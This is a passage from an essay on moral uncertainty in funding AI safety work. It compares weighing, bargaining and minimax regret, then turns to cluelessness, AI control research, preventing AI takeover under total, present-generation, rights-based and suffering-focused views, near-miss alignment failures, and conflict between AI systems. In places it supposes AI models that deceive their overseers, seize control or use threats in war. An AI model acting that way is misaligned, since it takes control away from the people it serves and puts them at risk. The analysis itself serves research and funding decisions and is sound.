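Weighing, bargaining and minimax regret agree if one grant is best on every view, or if there is a good compromise and no view is much more credible than the rest. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give a simple case with two views. One option scores 1 on the first view and 0 on the second, another does the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.7 on both. If the donor's credence in each view is between 30% and 70%, expected choiceworthiness, minimax regret and Nash bargaining with a disagreement point of zero on both views all pick the compromise.

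At 90% credence in the first view, the three methods recommend different allocations. Expected choiceworthiness puts all the money into that view's top option. Nash bargaining puts two thirds there and one third into the compromise. Minimax regret puts everything into the compromise, and would do so even at 99.9% credence. If the compromise scored 0.4 on both views instead of 0.7, expected choiceworthiness would never choose it, and the other two methods would divide the money between the extremes. So donors should find out how good the compromise is before they argue about methods. Whether it scores 0.4 or 0.7 may matter more than which method they use, and research can narrow that range.

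Weighing moral views is the natural default for a person giving her own money, provided she can compare the stakes across those views even roughly. If one far-fetched view begins to determine every decision, she has good reason to distrust the calculation and try bargaining as a check.

A foundation's board is different because its members are real people who can be cheated, resign or trade. Its rules also set an actual disagreement point, which is what happens if the trustees deadlock. The money may stay in the bank, or each trustee may get a share to spend. The table of bargains suggests that this rule could move more money than a year of argument about ethics. The trustees should settle it before they see any proposals, when nobody yet knows who it will favour. They can still use regrets to see who is giving up most.

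Public bodies have the weakest case for using expected choiceworthiness, because a few officials would supply the credences, while the burdens would fall on people who never accepted those credences. Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues have adapted Rethink Priorities' tool to simulate democratic decisions about healthcare budgets. A simulation like this could show a ministry which allocations are acceptable under most moral views. But simulated delegates cannot consent for anyone, and a minister could hardly defend a lottery, or a secret deal between such delegates, to the citizens who lost by it. Elected representatives already bargain in public, and voters can remove them if they bargain badly.

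## The sceptical position: we may not know which work helps on any view

Every score in the tables so far rests on an assumption about what a grant would do. Some philosophers and researchers doubt that anyone can justify such assumptions about work whose main effects lie in the far future. They could accept rough forecasts, but they worry that for many projects nobody knows even whether the project does more good than harm on any moral view that counts distant consequences. Minimax regret, moral weights and bargaining would then lack the estimates they need to compare those projects.

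### Simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves begins *Cluelessness* (2016) with a trivial good deed, helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that day, and so everything that child goes on to do. These effects will not actually cancel out. If each of n independent effects adds or removes one unit of value at random, the typical size of the total grows with the square root of n. It averages about 8 units after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000.

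But the effects do cancel in expectation. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past her does. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is no obstacle to acting.

Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when we have specific reasons to expect one option's unforeseeable consequences to be much better than another's, other reasons to expect them to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. For example, charity evaluators rate malaria bednets mainly by how many young children's deaths they prevent. Preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetric, so a donor can't simply assume they cancel out.

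### Safety research that might speed up AI

The laboratory could spend its $10 million on better ways to see what an AI model is doing. These tools could catch a model that is plotting against its overseers. They could also show engineers how to build a more capable model, or make a company confident enough to release a model too early. Training language models on human feedback had similarly mixed effects. It began partly as safety research and later helped turn chatbots into popular products.

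Say the research helps with chance q and otherwise does equal harm. If the benefit counts as 1, the expected value is

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1.

If the evidence supports any q from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value runs from −0.2 to +0.2. Philosophers who favour imprecise probabilities think the trustees should keep the whole range of q, because the evidence doesn't single out one value. The trustees then need a rule for choosing without a single q. Greaves discusses the first three rules in the table, and the last two are common alternatives.

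| Rule | Verdict on the grant |
|---|---|
| Liberal: an option is allowed unless another is better at every q | Funding and not funding are both allowed |
| Restrictive: an option is allowed only if no other is better at any q | Neither is allowed |
| Supervaluational: an option is clearly allowed if it is best at every q, and clearly forbidden if something beats it at every q | Neither is clearly allowed or clearly forbidden |
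| Pick the option with the highest worst-case expected value | Keep the money |
| Minimax regret across values of q | A tie, with a largest regret of 0.2 either way |

Greaves thinks the supervaluational rule best explains why such choices feel so uncomfortable. Under the first two rules, both options have the same status, so the trustees could comfortably toss a coin.

The range also differs from an ordinary tie. If the trustees were sure that q was exactly 0.5, any small bonus would break the tie. Suppose the grant also trains some young researchers, which is worth 0.05 for certain. The expected value now runs from −0.15 to +0.25, which still includes zero, so the choice remains unsettled. The bonus would have to exceed 0.2 to make the grant better at every q.

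Greaves is unsure how seriously to take this problem. Choosing a degree, having a child and going to war have the same structure as choosing where to donate, and most people make such decisions without being paralysed. She suggests that donors who feel paralysed are either overreacting or uncomfortable for some other reason.

### Why agreement among moral views does not help

In the minimax regret example, conflict reduction appeared to have broad support, scoring 60 on the total view, 70 on the suffering-focused view and 50 on the present-generation view. Suppose those are the scores if the grant works, and a failure would do equal harm. If the probability of success, q, is 0.6, the expected scores are 12, 14 and 10. If q is 0.4, they are −12, −14 and −10. The three views agree in both cases because they all rely on the same forecast, so an error in that forecast would make all three scores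 wrong.

When trustees with rival moral views agree on a goal, their agreement is good evidence that the goal is worth pursuing. It adds no evidence that a project will achieve the goal, because their moral views only determine which outcomes they want.

The rights-based view is partly exempt from this problem. The fourth trustee can reject a grant because it relies on deceiving people or puts them at risk without their consent, whatever its long-term effects. But such reasons mostly rule grants out. When she wants to fund a campaign against concentrated power, she too has to ask whether it might provoke the kind of power grab it is meant to prevent.

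### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) bases a stronger form of scepticism on what he calls unawareness. Some important futures have not occurred to anyone, and the ones people do consider are too vague to score. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips and one that leaves humanity 1% of the reachable universe.

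DiGiovanni argues against assuming that the unknown possibilities favour no option in particular, because the possibilities people notice are not a fair sample. People who are eager to act tend to notice reasons for acting, and they get many of their ideas from the same friends and websites. Suppose a campaigner for the welfare of digital minds learns that her work might help a hostile AI win public sympathy and take over. She should probably become more pessimistic about the other effects she has missed, but nobody can tell her by how much.

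His main example is AI control, meaning methods for keeping AI systems in check even if they are hostile. He considers who ends up shaping the future, multiplies the change in each outcome's chance by that outcome's value, and adds up the results. The table shows that changing one disputed value can reverse the answer.

| Who shapes the future | Change in chance | Value, optimistic about humans | Value, pessimistic about humans |
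|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the work | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

Side effects can also change whether the work does good or harm. In another pair of cases, the work lowers the chance of a rogue AI future by 0.2 points. It does good if all of that probability shifts to benevolent humans, but slight harm if only a fifth does and the rest shifts to other bad outcomes, such as a war with new weapons.

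DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, since he thinks nobody has grounds for better ones. In the pessimistic column, a future under rogue AI is worth three and a half times as much as one under benevolent humans, which is hard to accept on some moral views. It may be possible on the values he has in mind, which count everyone who will ever live, wherever they are. The secretary can dismiss that ranking if the takeover would kill everyone alive today. For her, the doubt is mostly about side effects.

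Greaves and William MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, think the range of reasonable probabilities is much narrower. They exclude even probabilities so pessimistic that work on AI risk would save only one life per $100,000. This may be the central disagreement, and neither side can measure how wide the range should be.

### A double demand

DiGiovanni distinguishes two conditions for a project. Its intended outcome must be better than the alternative, and the project must help bring about that outcome without side effects that outweigh the gain. A board with several moral views must check the outcome against each view and the project's effects against each plausible account of the facts.

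Few grants may pass every test. If a grant had an independent 90% chance of passing each one, it would have a 66% chance of passing on all four moral views under one set of beliefs about AI, but only a 28% chance under three sets. The true figure would be higher, since a grant that backfires on one view often backfires on others too. But three sets of beliefs is very few, and testing more could lower the figure.

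On the invented scores at the start, conflict reduction was the only grant that did no harm on any view. But if AI systems that learn to bargain might also learn to extort, we don't know whether even conflict reduction does more good than harm, and no grant on the list passes the test. Leaving the money in the bank appears to pass only because the tables define its value as zero. Deciding not to fund something also has distant consequences, so the sceptical argument applies equally to inaction.

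Robust decision making can reveal some futures the trustees had not considered, but Mogensen and Thorstad expect some unawareness will always remain. They mention the hope that an option which does acceptably in every known future is also more likely to avoid catastrophe in unknown ones, but are not sure they would endorse that hope.

### Using best guesses anyway

The most common reply is that the trustees have to do something with the money, so they should act on their best guess. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, answers that being forced to choose does not give anyone a reason to choose one option over another. If they act on their best guesses, a trustee who puts q at 0.51 should fund the research and one who puts it at 0.49 should not, though neither could justify such a precise estimate.

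Defenders of best guesses point out that skilled forecasters do better than chance on complicated political questions without listing every possible cause. Sceptics reply that wars and elections involve familiar human motives, whereas nobody has experience with superintelligence. Forecasters' estimates of AI risk have also differed by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate.

DiGiovanni argues that a donor who relies on best guesses has to make them for every consideration that might matter, not just the convenient ones. This includes far-fetched considerations, such as how alien civilisations would use the space that humans leave empty. The donor should also pay a lot for information. At q = 0.5, the grant has an expected value of zero, but a study that revealed in advance whether the research would help or harm would be worth 0.5, because she could then fund the research only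 if it would help.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply to DiGiovanni, distinguishes between a question that is hard to answer and one on which nobody could form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they looked into it. Saying that a question is of the second kind is a much stronger claim, and examples of hard questions do not establish it. This seems right as a point about the burden of proof. But a board that meets next month needs a judgement it can defend by then, and the possibility of a better one later may not help.

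In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum published entries from a competition for critiques of the argument. One of them, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that there is no clear line between problems that people understand well enough to trust their best guess and those on which they must suspend judgement. DiGiovanni's test is whether the answer changes with arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. The lack of a clear line does not refute him, since some problems can still clearly require suspending judgement, but it does mean that a sceptic has to make the case for each grant separately. People may be able to trust their best guess about a study of how AI systems fail in hospitals, even if they cannot do so for an attempt to shape civilisation for a million years.

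### Setting aside what nobody can assess

The researcher Jesse Clifton has explored a different response, known as bracketing. If the trustees can assess some of a grant's effects and are clueless about the rest, they set the rest aside and base their decision on the effects they can assess. They treat the unknown effects as giving them no reason for or against the grant, without assuming that those effects add up to zero or any other total.

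It is hard to decide which effects belong together. The chair might say that the laboratory's research will do good by exposing flaws in today's models, and that she is clueless about its other effects. The treasurer might say the same about everything except the harm done when the published results help some company build a stronger model. Both have followed the rule correctly, yet they reach opposite conclusions. Defenders of bracketing therefore need an independent reason to prefer one grouping. Some recent proposals group effects by the person they happen to, or by the strength of each person's claim to help.

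Bracketing usually favours near-term causes, because near-term effects are the ones people can assess. A donor could also give more weight to near-term effects directly. The secretary's moral view implies this weighting, and she can judge a grant by whether it protects people in the next few decades. The chair and the treasurer can't do the same without giving up most of what they care about. The competition entry *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* uses "total expected value" to mean the expected value of all of a choice's consequences, however distant. A project's effects over ten years may be a poor guide to that total, as the bednets show.

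Short-term forecasts can also be unreliable. If AI transforms the world within ten years, the secretary has to forecast events as unfamiliar as any the chair considers. She gains most from near-term projects with quick feedback, such as reducing the harm that existing AI systems do.

### Risk factors and keeping options open

Writers on s-risks often respond to uncertainty by looking for risk factors, much as a doctor who can't predict which disease a patient will get can still advise against smoking. Magnus Vinding recommends finding factors that tend to make many bad outcomes more likely and tracking them as proxies for future suffering. One example is a lasting rise in sadism among powerful people. Others restate the factors as positive goals, such as more cooperation, more concern for suffering and better safeguards against malevolent leaders. They expect the worst outcomes where several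 risk factors coincide, so they would keep all of them at moderate levels instead of trying to eliminate one.

The approach has an advantage for a divided board, because hardly any moral view favours sadistic rulers. It largely meets the first half of the double demand, which concerns outcomes, but does less for the second. The trustees still have to find a grant that reduces sadism among the powerful, and a clumsy screening programme might teach dangerous people to hide it. The medical comparison also makes the proxies seem better supported than they are. Doctors learned about smoking by following many thousands of patients until they fell ill or died, whereas nobody has observed an s-risk come about. Even cooperation could backfire if it helped a few powerful groups to impose bad values permanently.

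The trustees could also save the money, fund quiet research and let better-informed successors decide. In the example, suppose they learn within two years whether q is 0.4 or 0.6. They then fund the work only if q is 0.6, which yields 0.2, and otherwise get zero. Waiting is at least as good as funding now at either value, provided that delay doesn't weaken the work's effects. If delay halves them, waiting yields 0.1 when q is 0.6, compared with 0.2 from funding now, so neither option is better at both values.

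DiGiovanni sees further problems with this approach, since other donors may copy the foundation and miss an urgent opportunity, and some mistakes become permanent before anyone knows how to fix them. Recruiting more people to the cause has larger risks, because a movement can attract attention to the technology it fears. Some people in AI safety now suspect that early warnings about advanced AI helped to inspire companies that are building it. Saving money and doing research discreetly seem less risky, which is a modest reason to prefer them but doesn't prove that they do good overall.

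### What would narrow the doubt

To tell whether the laboratory's grant has positive expected value, the trustees only need to know which side of a threshold q is on. If a failure does k times as much harm as a success does good, the expected value is q − k(1 − q), which is positive when q is above k/(1 + k). With k = 1, the threshold is 0.5, in the middle of the range. If k is 0.5, the threshold falls to one third and the expected value runs from +0.1 to +0.4, so the grant is worth funding at every q in the range, even though the trustees know no more about q. It may therefore be easier to limit the possible harm, for instance by sharing sensitive results only with people who need them to make AI safer, than to forecast better.

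Past projects could supply evidence about both q and k. Independent judges could review a large sample of old safety research and estimate whether each project mainly made AI safer or mainly sped up its development, and by how much. If 14 of 20 projects had helped, the usual 95% range for the underlying rate would be about 48% to 85%, which still includes 50%. If 70 of 100 had helped, it would be about 60% to 78%. The judges would often disagree about what would have happened without a project, and the next project may be unlike any in the sample.

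Forecasts need a similar check. DiGiovanni proposes testing forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often discoveries have overturned earlier thinking, to see which still work where this happens often. If some do, best guesses about AI would deserve more trust. If none do, sceptics would have evidence for a claim that now rests largely on intuition.

Such studies would mostly concern effects observable within years or decades. They might show that safety research usually makes AI safer, which could be enough for the secretary. The chair and the treasurer would also need to know whether a future under human control turns out well, and there is no track record for that.

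## Does preventing an AI takeover hold up on every view?

Takeover prevention depends more than any other grant on whether a future under human control would turn out well, because its purpose is to keep humans in control. In a lecture that Wells (2026) describes in *Driverless*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a president who wants to stop them is as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover need not kill everyone.

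Even if the laboratory's work makes an AI takeover less likely, the trustees still have to ask what would happen with and without one, and they will judge the answers differently.

### The size of the future

The usual argument on the total view has three premises: the expected number of future people is enormous, their lives will be good on average, and more good lives make the world better. Shulman and Thornley set out these premises but don't rely on them. If the Earth supports eight billion people with 80-year lives for another million years, about 100 trillion people will be born. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 100 million of those lives in expectation, compared with 8,000 of the people alive today.

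This argument is against an empty future, but a takeover may not leave the future empty. On the total view, an AI civilisation is worth as much as a human one if it contains as much happiness. The chair therefore has to believe that AI systems which seized power would create much less value than humans would. If their future were worth half as much as ours, preventing a takeover would do only half as much good as the extinction argument implies, and if it were worth more than ours, she should allow the takeover.

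### Better futures or more survival?

Some people who share most of the chair's values doubt that survival should be her priority. Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays from a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, makes the case for improving the futures in which humanity survives. MacAskill (2026), in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, approximates the value of the future as

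V = S × F.

S is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is how good the future will be if we do, as a share of the best feasible future. Extinction and a takeover by misaligned AI both count as near-total losses.

Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, which are close to MacAskill's own estimates. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the surviving futures perfect would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

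No grant will fully solve either problem, so the chair should compare small improvements. A percentage point of S is worth F and a point of F is worth S, so with these figures a point of F is worth eight times as much. The laboratory should therefore get the money only if $10 million buys more than eight times as many points of S as of F. It might well, because engineers can at least test whether a model deceives them, whereas raising F by even a hundredth of a point means predictably improving a civilisation that could last for millions of years. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his position and claims only that the two kinds of work deserve roughly similar priority.

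Even if a higher risk of takeover lowers S from 80% to 50%, a point of F is still worth five times as much as a point of S. But if F is also 50%, the two are worth the same. The chair's choice may therefore depend more on her estimate of F than on the latest takeover forecast. MacAskill's figure for F is low because he believes a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what is possible. Someone who thinks most of the available value lies in a free, healthy and peaceful society would choose a much higher figure.

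MacAskill also uses the economist Philip Trammell's argument that the worlds safety work saves may have worse futures than most, because a world that only just avoids catastrophe is probably worse coordinated. If F is 5% in such worlds instead of 10%, saving them is worth half as much.

On the total view, preventing an AI takeover probably does good but may not be the best use of a grant. It also overlaps with improving values and institutions. MacAskill wants society to reach a state in which it can guide itself towards the best outcomes, and he thinks existential risk would be very low in that state. Better values and institutions would be of little use to people who had already lost control to an AI system.

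### Eight billion people are enough

The secretary, who cares about people alive now, doesn't need to estimate the value of the far future. Cutting the risk that AI kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today, in expectation. If the laboratory could do this with $10 million, it would save lives for $12.50 each.

Nobody knows whether the grant would achieve that much, but it could achieve far less and still be worthwhile. If another charity saves a life for every $5,000, it would save 2,000 people with the same money. The laboratory would match this by cutting the risk by one in four million.

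Shulman and Thornley make a similar case for governments, based on the methods American agencies use to assess road safety. They consider a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. The table shows their calculation for the United States over a decade.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
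| Chance that a given American dies in one | at least 5/9 |
| American lives saved in expectation | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
| Cost of the measures | under $400 billion |

About 80% of the benefit, worth $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the measures would pass a cost-benefit test even if nobody counted future generations. Shulman and Thornley use this argument partly because the argument from the size of the future would also justify heavy taxes and deep cuts in public services in return for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

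The weak point is the claim that the measures would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. Also, most of the money would go to pandemic defences, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By their method, though, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points.

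They also assume that the risk is the same in every decade, and note that the most dangerous period for AI might be more than ten years away. Recent forecasts put it much closer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate by the research group METR that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Christiano, interviewed by Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano*, put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

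The cost-benefit argument starts from an AI risk of 10% over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.1% a year, so Christiano's estimate for the next year is roughly a hundred times higher. If the danger comes earlier, the benefit of preventing it is also discounted less. If the $1.27 trillion benefit came after one year instead of ten, it would be worth $1.19 trillion today instead of $646 billion.

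But if the danger comes sooner, there is less time to prevent it. A research programme that needs five years will achieve little if the crisis comes in 2027. Shorter timelines therefore strengthen the case for takeover prevention as a whole but weaken the case for its slower projects. The secretary should ask each applicant when the results will be ready to use.

Bostrom's argument for building superintelligence soon makes most of this work more valuable. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with a safe one. Lowering the risk at launch by one percentage point then adds 14 expected years to each person's life. If superintelligence would not lengthen anyone's life, the same cut would add only 0.4 years. The exception is safety work that causes a long delay, since about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime. On the present-generation view,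 people who want to hurry and people who want to wait can both fund the laboratory's tests.

### Whom a takeover would wrong

The fourth trustee asks whom a takeover would wrong. Finneron-Burns (2020), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She is a contractualist, so she thinks an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. On her account, only the harms to existing people make extinction wrong, because people who never exist cannot reject a principle.

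Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that merely possible people could have claims too. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, they argue that letting humanity end, even if everyone alive agreed to it, would wrong the forebears who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

A violent takeover would be wrong on all of these accounts, so the fourth trustee can support the laboratory without choosing between them. The accounts differ on a peaceful handover. Suppose everyone alive freely decided to have no children and leave the world to AI systems. This would wrong nobody who exists, but it might still wrong our ancestors, unless they would have been content with machines as their heirs.

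Consent gives her a more direct reason to act. A company that builds a system it may not be able to control exposes billions of people to a risk they never accepted. One rule from the debate about rights and risk forbids any act with more than a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person. If the chance of a takeover this year is 10%, and only one takeover in ten would kill anybody, the risk is still 1%, or ten times the limit. Several companies share responsibility for that risk, but it's hard to see why that would make it acceptable to the people who bear it.

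Lawyers have made a related argument from human rights treaties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases an international duty to regulate AI on the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European and American human rights conventions all protect. This would make prevention a duty states already owe their citizens. But the right to life can also support building AI. UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect that right.

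By Christiano's definition, an AI takeover could leave everybody alive, healthy and well fed. The secretary would have little to object to in that case, and the chair and the treasurer would judge the takeover by the happiness and suffering that followed. Only the fourth trustee would object that humans had lost the right to govern themselves. For the same reason, she might reject some ways of preventing a takeover, such as a programme that monitored everyone's computers or gave one government control of all advanced AI.

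### When extinction is not the worst outcome

The case for preventing an AI takeover is hardest to make to someone with a strict suffering-focused view. Suffering on a cosmic scale would probably require someone or something to spread through space, and if humanity dies out, nobody from Earth will. Other civilisations might suffer whether or not we survive, but we have seen no sign of any. On this view, preventing extinction as such therefore does little good and may do harm.

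The case against preventing pandemics and nuclear war is weaker than it looks, because survivors would probably rebuild. By one rough guess, there is an 80–93% chance that such a catastrophe would only delay the settlement of space. The later civilisation might have worse values or more conflict than ours. Preventing the catastrophe would avoid that risk, but it would also make settlement somewhat more likely. Suffering-focused writers who have weighed these effects tend to conclude, without much confidence, that the treasurer should spend her money elsewhere.

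An AI takeover is different because it may not leave the universe empty. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, so a powerful AI system would have reason to expand into space. It might run huge numbers of digital workers that can suffer, or simulate the evolution of animals for research. If it didn't care about suffering, it would accept any amount of it for a slight gain in efficiency. A system that shared human compassion would give up some efficiency to avoid this. Someone who wants to reduce suffering can therefore have reason to support alignment, even if they don't mind whether humanity survives.

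The toy model of robust decision making treated every failure as an empty future, and a small change removes that assumption. As before, a good future counts as 1, an empty one as 0 and a terrible one as −w, where w is the weight of suffering against happiness. Suppose human-run futures are terrible with chance p and otherwise good. AI-run futures are terrible with chance r, good with chance a and otherwise empty. For each unit of probability that a grant moves from AI-run to human-run futures, the value changes by

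(1 − p − a) + w(r − p).

If r is at least p, the second term cannot be negative, and the first cannot be either, because a is at most 1 − r. Prevention then does good, or at worst no harm, however heavily the treasurer weighs suffering. If r is less than p, prevention does harm whenever w is above (1 − p − a)/(p − r).

The table shows this limit when 10% of human-run futures are terrible and no AI-run futures are good.

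| Chance that an AI-run future is terrible | Prevention does harm if w is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 9 |
| 5% | 18 |
| 9% | 90 |
| 10% or more | no limit |

The top row matches the original toy model. Even a modest chance that AI-run futures are terrible makes takeover prevention acceptable to many more people. But if suffering outweighs any amount of happiness, w has no upper bound, and prevention is unacceptable if r is even slightly below p.

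The comparison should also include severity, because some terrible futures are worse than others. Suppose 20% of AI-run futures are terrible, with 1 unit of suffering each, and 5% of human-run futures are terrible, with 10 units each. The expected suffering is then 0.2 units in an AI-run future and 0.5 in a human-run one. If no AI-run futures are good, prevention does more harm than good for anyone who sets w above about 3 per unit, even though it makes terrible futures less likely.

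If r is lower than p, whether prevention does good or harm depends on w. In Forethought's introductory essay, MacAskill mentions draft work on moral uncertainty in which he gives suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of happiness. In the top row of the table, prevention does good if w is 4 and harm if w is 10. On a suffering-focused view, w may be 100 or more, and prevention then does harm even in the third row, where r is only one percentage point below p.

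### Failures that come close to success

The formula assumes that a grant only moves probability from AI-run futures to human-run ones, but alignment research may also change what AI-run futures are like. Unlike a system with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, a system that almost shares human values cares about minds, but it may get something important wrong about them. Suffering-focused writers call this a near miss.

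An AI system that tries to create as many happy minds as possible, with a mistaken idea of happiness, could fill galaxies with miserable ones. Its makers might also permanently build in a definition of suffering that leaves out simple digital minds. If an AI system cares about people, hostile rivals could threaten to harm them. A small technical mistake can have a similar effect. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while training a language model, and the model learned to write the kind of text that human raters had scored worst. The researchers noticed and fixed the mistake, but that might not be possible with a system that had already taken over.

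Near misses could lead the treasurer to oppose work that succeeds at its main aim. In an invented example, terrible outcomes make up 5% of human-run futures, 10% of futures under an indifferent AI and 60% of near misses.

| | Human-run | Indifferent AI | Near miss | Chance of a terrible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 70% | 30% | 0% | 6.5% |
| Grant, without near misses | 80% | 20% | 0% | 6.0% |
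| Grant, with near misses | 80% | 15% | 5% | 8.5% |

In the last row, the grant halves the chance that an indifferent AI takes over but makes a terrible future more likely. If 20% of near misses were terrible, the grant would not change the chance of a terrible future. Nobody has a good estimate of the true share. Most near misses might involve no more suffering than an ordinary takeover, and a few might involve far more.

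The risk of a near miss depends on the kind of work. Trying to write a complete account of human values into an early AI system seems the most likely to produce one. Corrigibility research, which aims to make AI systems accept correction and shutdown, gives people more time to notice mistakes. The laboratory's tests for deception don't give a model any values, so they should produce fewer near misses than most alignment work. However, they could help a developer keep using a system whose values are slightly wrong.

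DiGiovanni concludes that solving alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. People could use obedient AI systems cruelly or carelessly, and an AI system could escape human control without causing great suffering. Other suffering-focused writers expect alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly good if researchers ignore the worst failures, and very good if they take care to avoid them. That gives the treasurer a reason to attach conditions to the laboratory's grant instead of voting against it.

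### Would humans do better than AI systems?

The main disagreement is therefore about whether human-run futures would contain less suffering than AI-run ones. The best reason to think they would is that most people dislike suffering and would give up something to prevent it, while an indifferent AI system would not. Humans who stay in control can also change their moral views, as they have about slavery.

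That second point is weaker than it seems. If careful and compassionate people are in charge, they will probably avoid s-risks without the treasurer's help. She worries about futures run by careless or cruel people, where the chance to reflect does little good. DiGiovanni adds that if people settle space before thinking these questions through, the distances between colonies could prevent them from acting together on what they learn.

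Humans also have motives for causing suffering that an indifferent AI system would lack. Some people enjoy cruelty, and many more want their enemies punished. People also like to create living things, so they might fill simulated worlds with beautiful animals, or fill games with characters that can feel. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* cites factory farming as evidence of how humanity treats beings it has power over, and expresses doubt that the wisest and most moral people will be the ones who control AI. Factory farming is especially worrying because it doesn't require cruelty, and most people who pay for it would rather the animals didn't suffer.

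The same essay suggests that even if AI systems escape human control, we might still have influenced what they want, for instance by making them less likely to have actively terrible values. Success would lower r, which helps the treasurer directly but makes preventing a takeover less valuable to her.

An indifferent AI seems likely to produce suffering more often than humans would, because compassion gives people some reason to hold back. The worst cases seem more likely to come from human motives, since they tend to involve cruelty, threats or distorted versions of human values. If so, r is higher than p, but a terrible human-run future may be worse than a terrible AI-run one. That supports preventing a takeover on moderate suffering-focused views but leaves the case for it in doubt on the strictest ones.

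Researchers could study some of this. If digital minds can't suffer, both kinds of future become much less dangerous, and most of the remaining risk comes from spreading animals and other living things through space. Researchers could also put AI models in situations where ignoring a simulated creature's distress would help them finish a task, and see whether the models still show concern for others when nobody has asked them to. They could train small models on slightly wrong goals and count how often the failures are harmless, useless or the reverse of what was intended. The results might not carry over to far more capable systems, but they would improve on the invented 60% in the table.

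Learning about p will be harder, because nobody can test how people would behave with the resources of a galaxy. Early signs may come from how people treat minds that cannot defend themselves. The treasurer would have good reason to lower her estimate if the countries that lead in AI ended factory farming, or if they passed laws protecting AI systems that might suffer before those systems became profitable.

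## Does reducing conflict between AI systems hold up?

The trustees split over takeover prevention because they disagree about whether a future under human control is worth protecting. Conflict reduction seems to avoid that disagreement, since a war between powerful AI systems would be bad whoever was in charge.

### The case for common ground

In *Common ground for longtermists*, Baumann (2020) argues that people who care about the long-term future should want fewer large wars, whether they focus on preventing extinction or extreme suffering. War could wipe out humanity or destroy civilisation, and it makes s-risks more likely. For example, an AI system at war might threaten to create suffering minds because its enemy cares about them, and then carry out the threat.

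*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025) makes a similar case by comparing the future to a lottery in which some tickets are terrible. Preventing extinction buys more tickets, while reducing s-risks makes the average ticket better. Someone who doubts that humanity should buy more tickets can still want better ones. Ajantaival includes escalating conflict among the risk factors that people with different priorities could tackle together. He adds that the agreement holds only if all else is equal.

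The case also holds for the other two trustees. A war between AI-run armies would kill people who are alive now, which is what the secretary most wants to prevent. The fourth trustee would object that those people never agreed to the risk, and that threats use them as leverage.

But the trustees may want to prevent different kinds of war. The chair and the secretary would see a war that quickly killed everyone as a catastrophe, while a treasurer with a strict suffering-focused view would worry far more about a war that left survivors in torment. A project could make one kind less likely without affecting the other.

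### Why rational agents fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so they should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. At even odds, each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from a war. Any split from 40–60 to 60–40 is therefore at least as good for both as fighting.

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon identifies two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach such a deal. One is that they have private information about their strength or resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. If A and B each believe they would win 65% of the time, each expects 55 from a war. Together they would need 110, but they have only 100 to share. A deal exists only if their estimates of their own chances add up to 120% or less.

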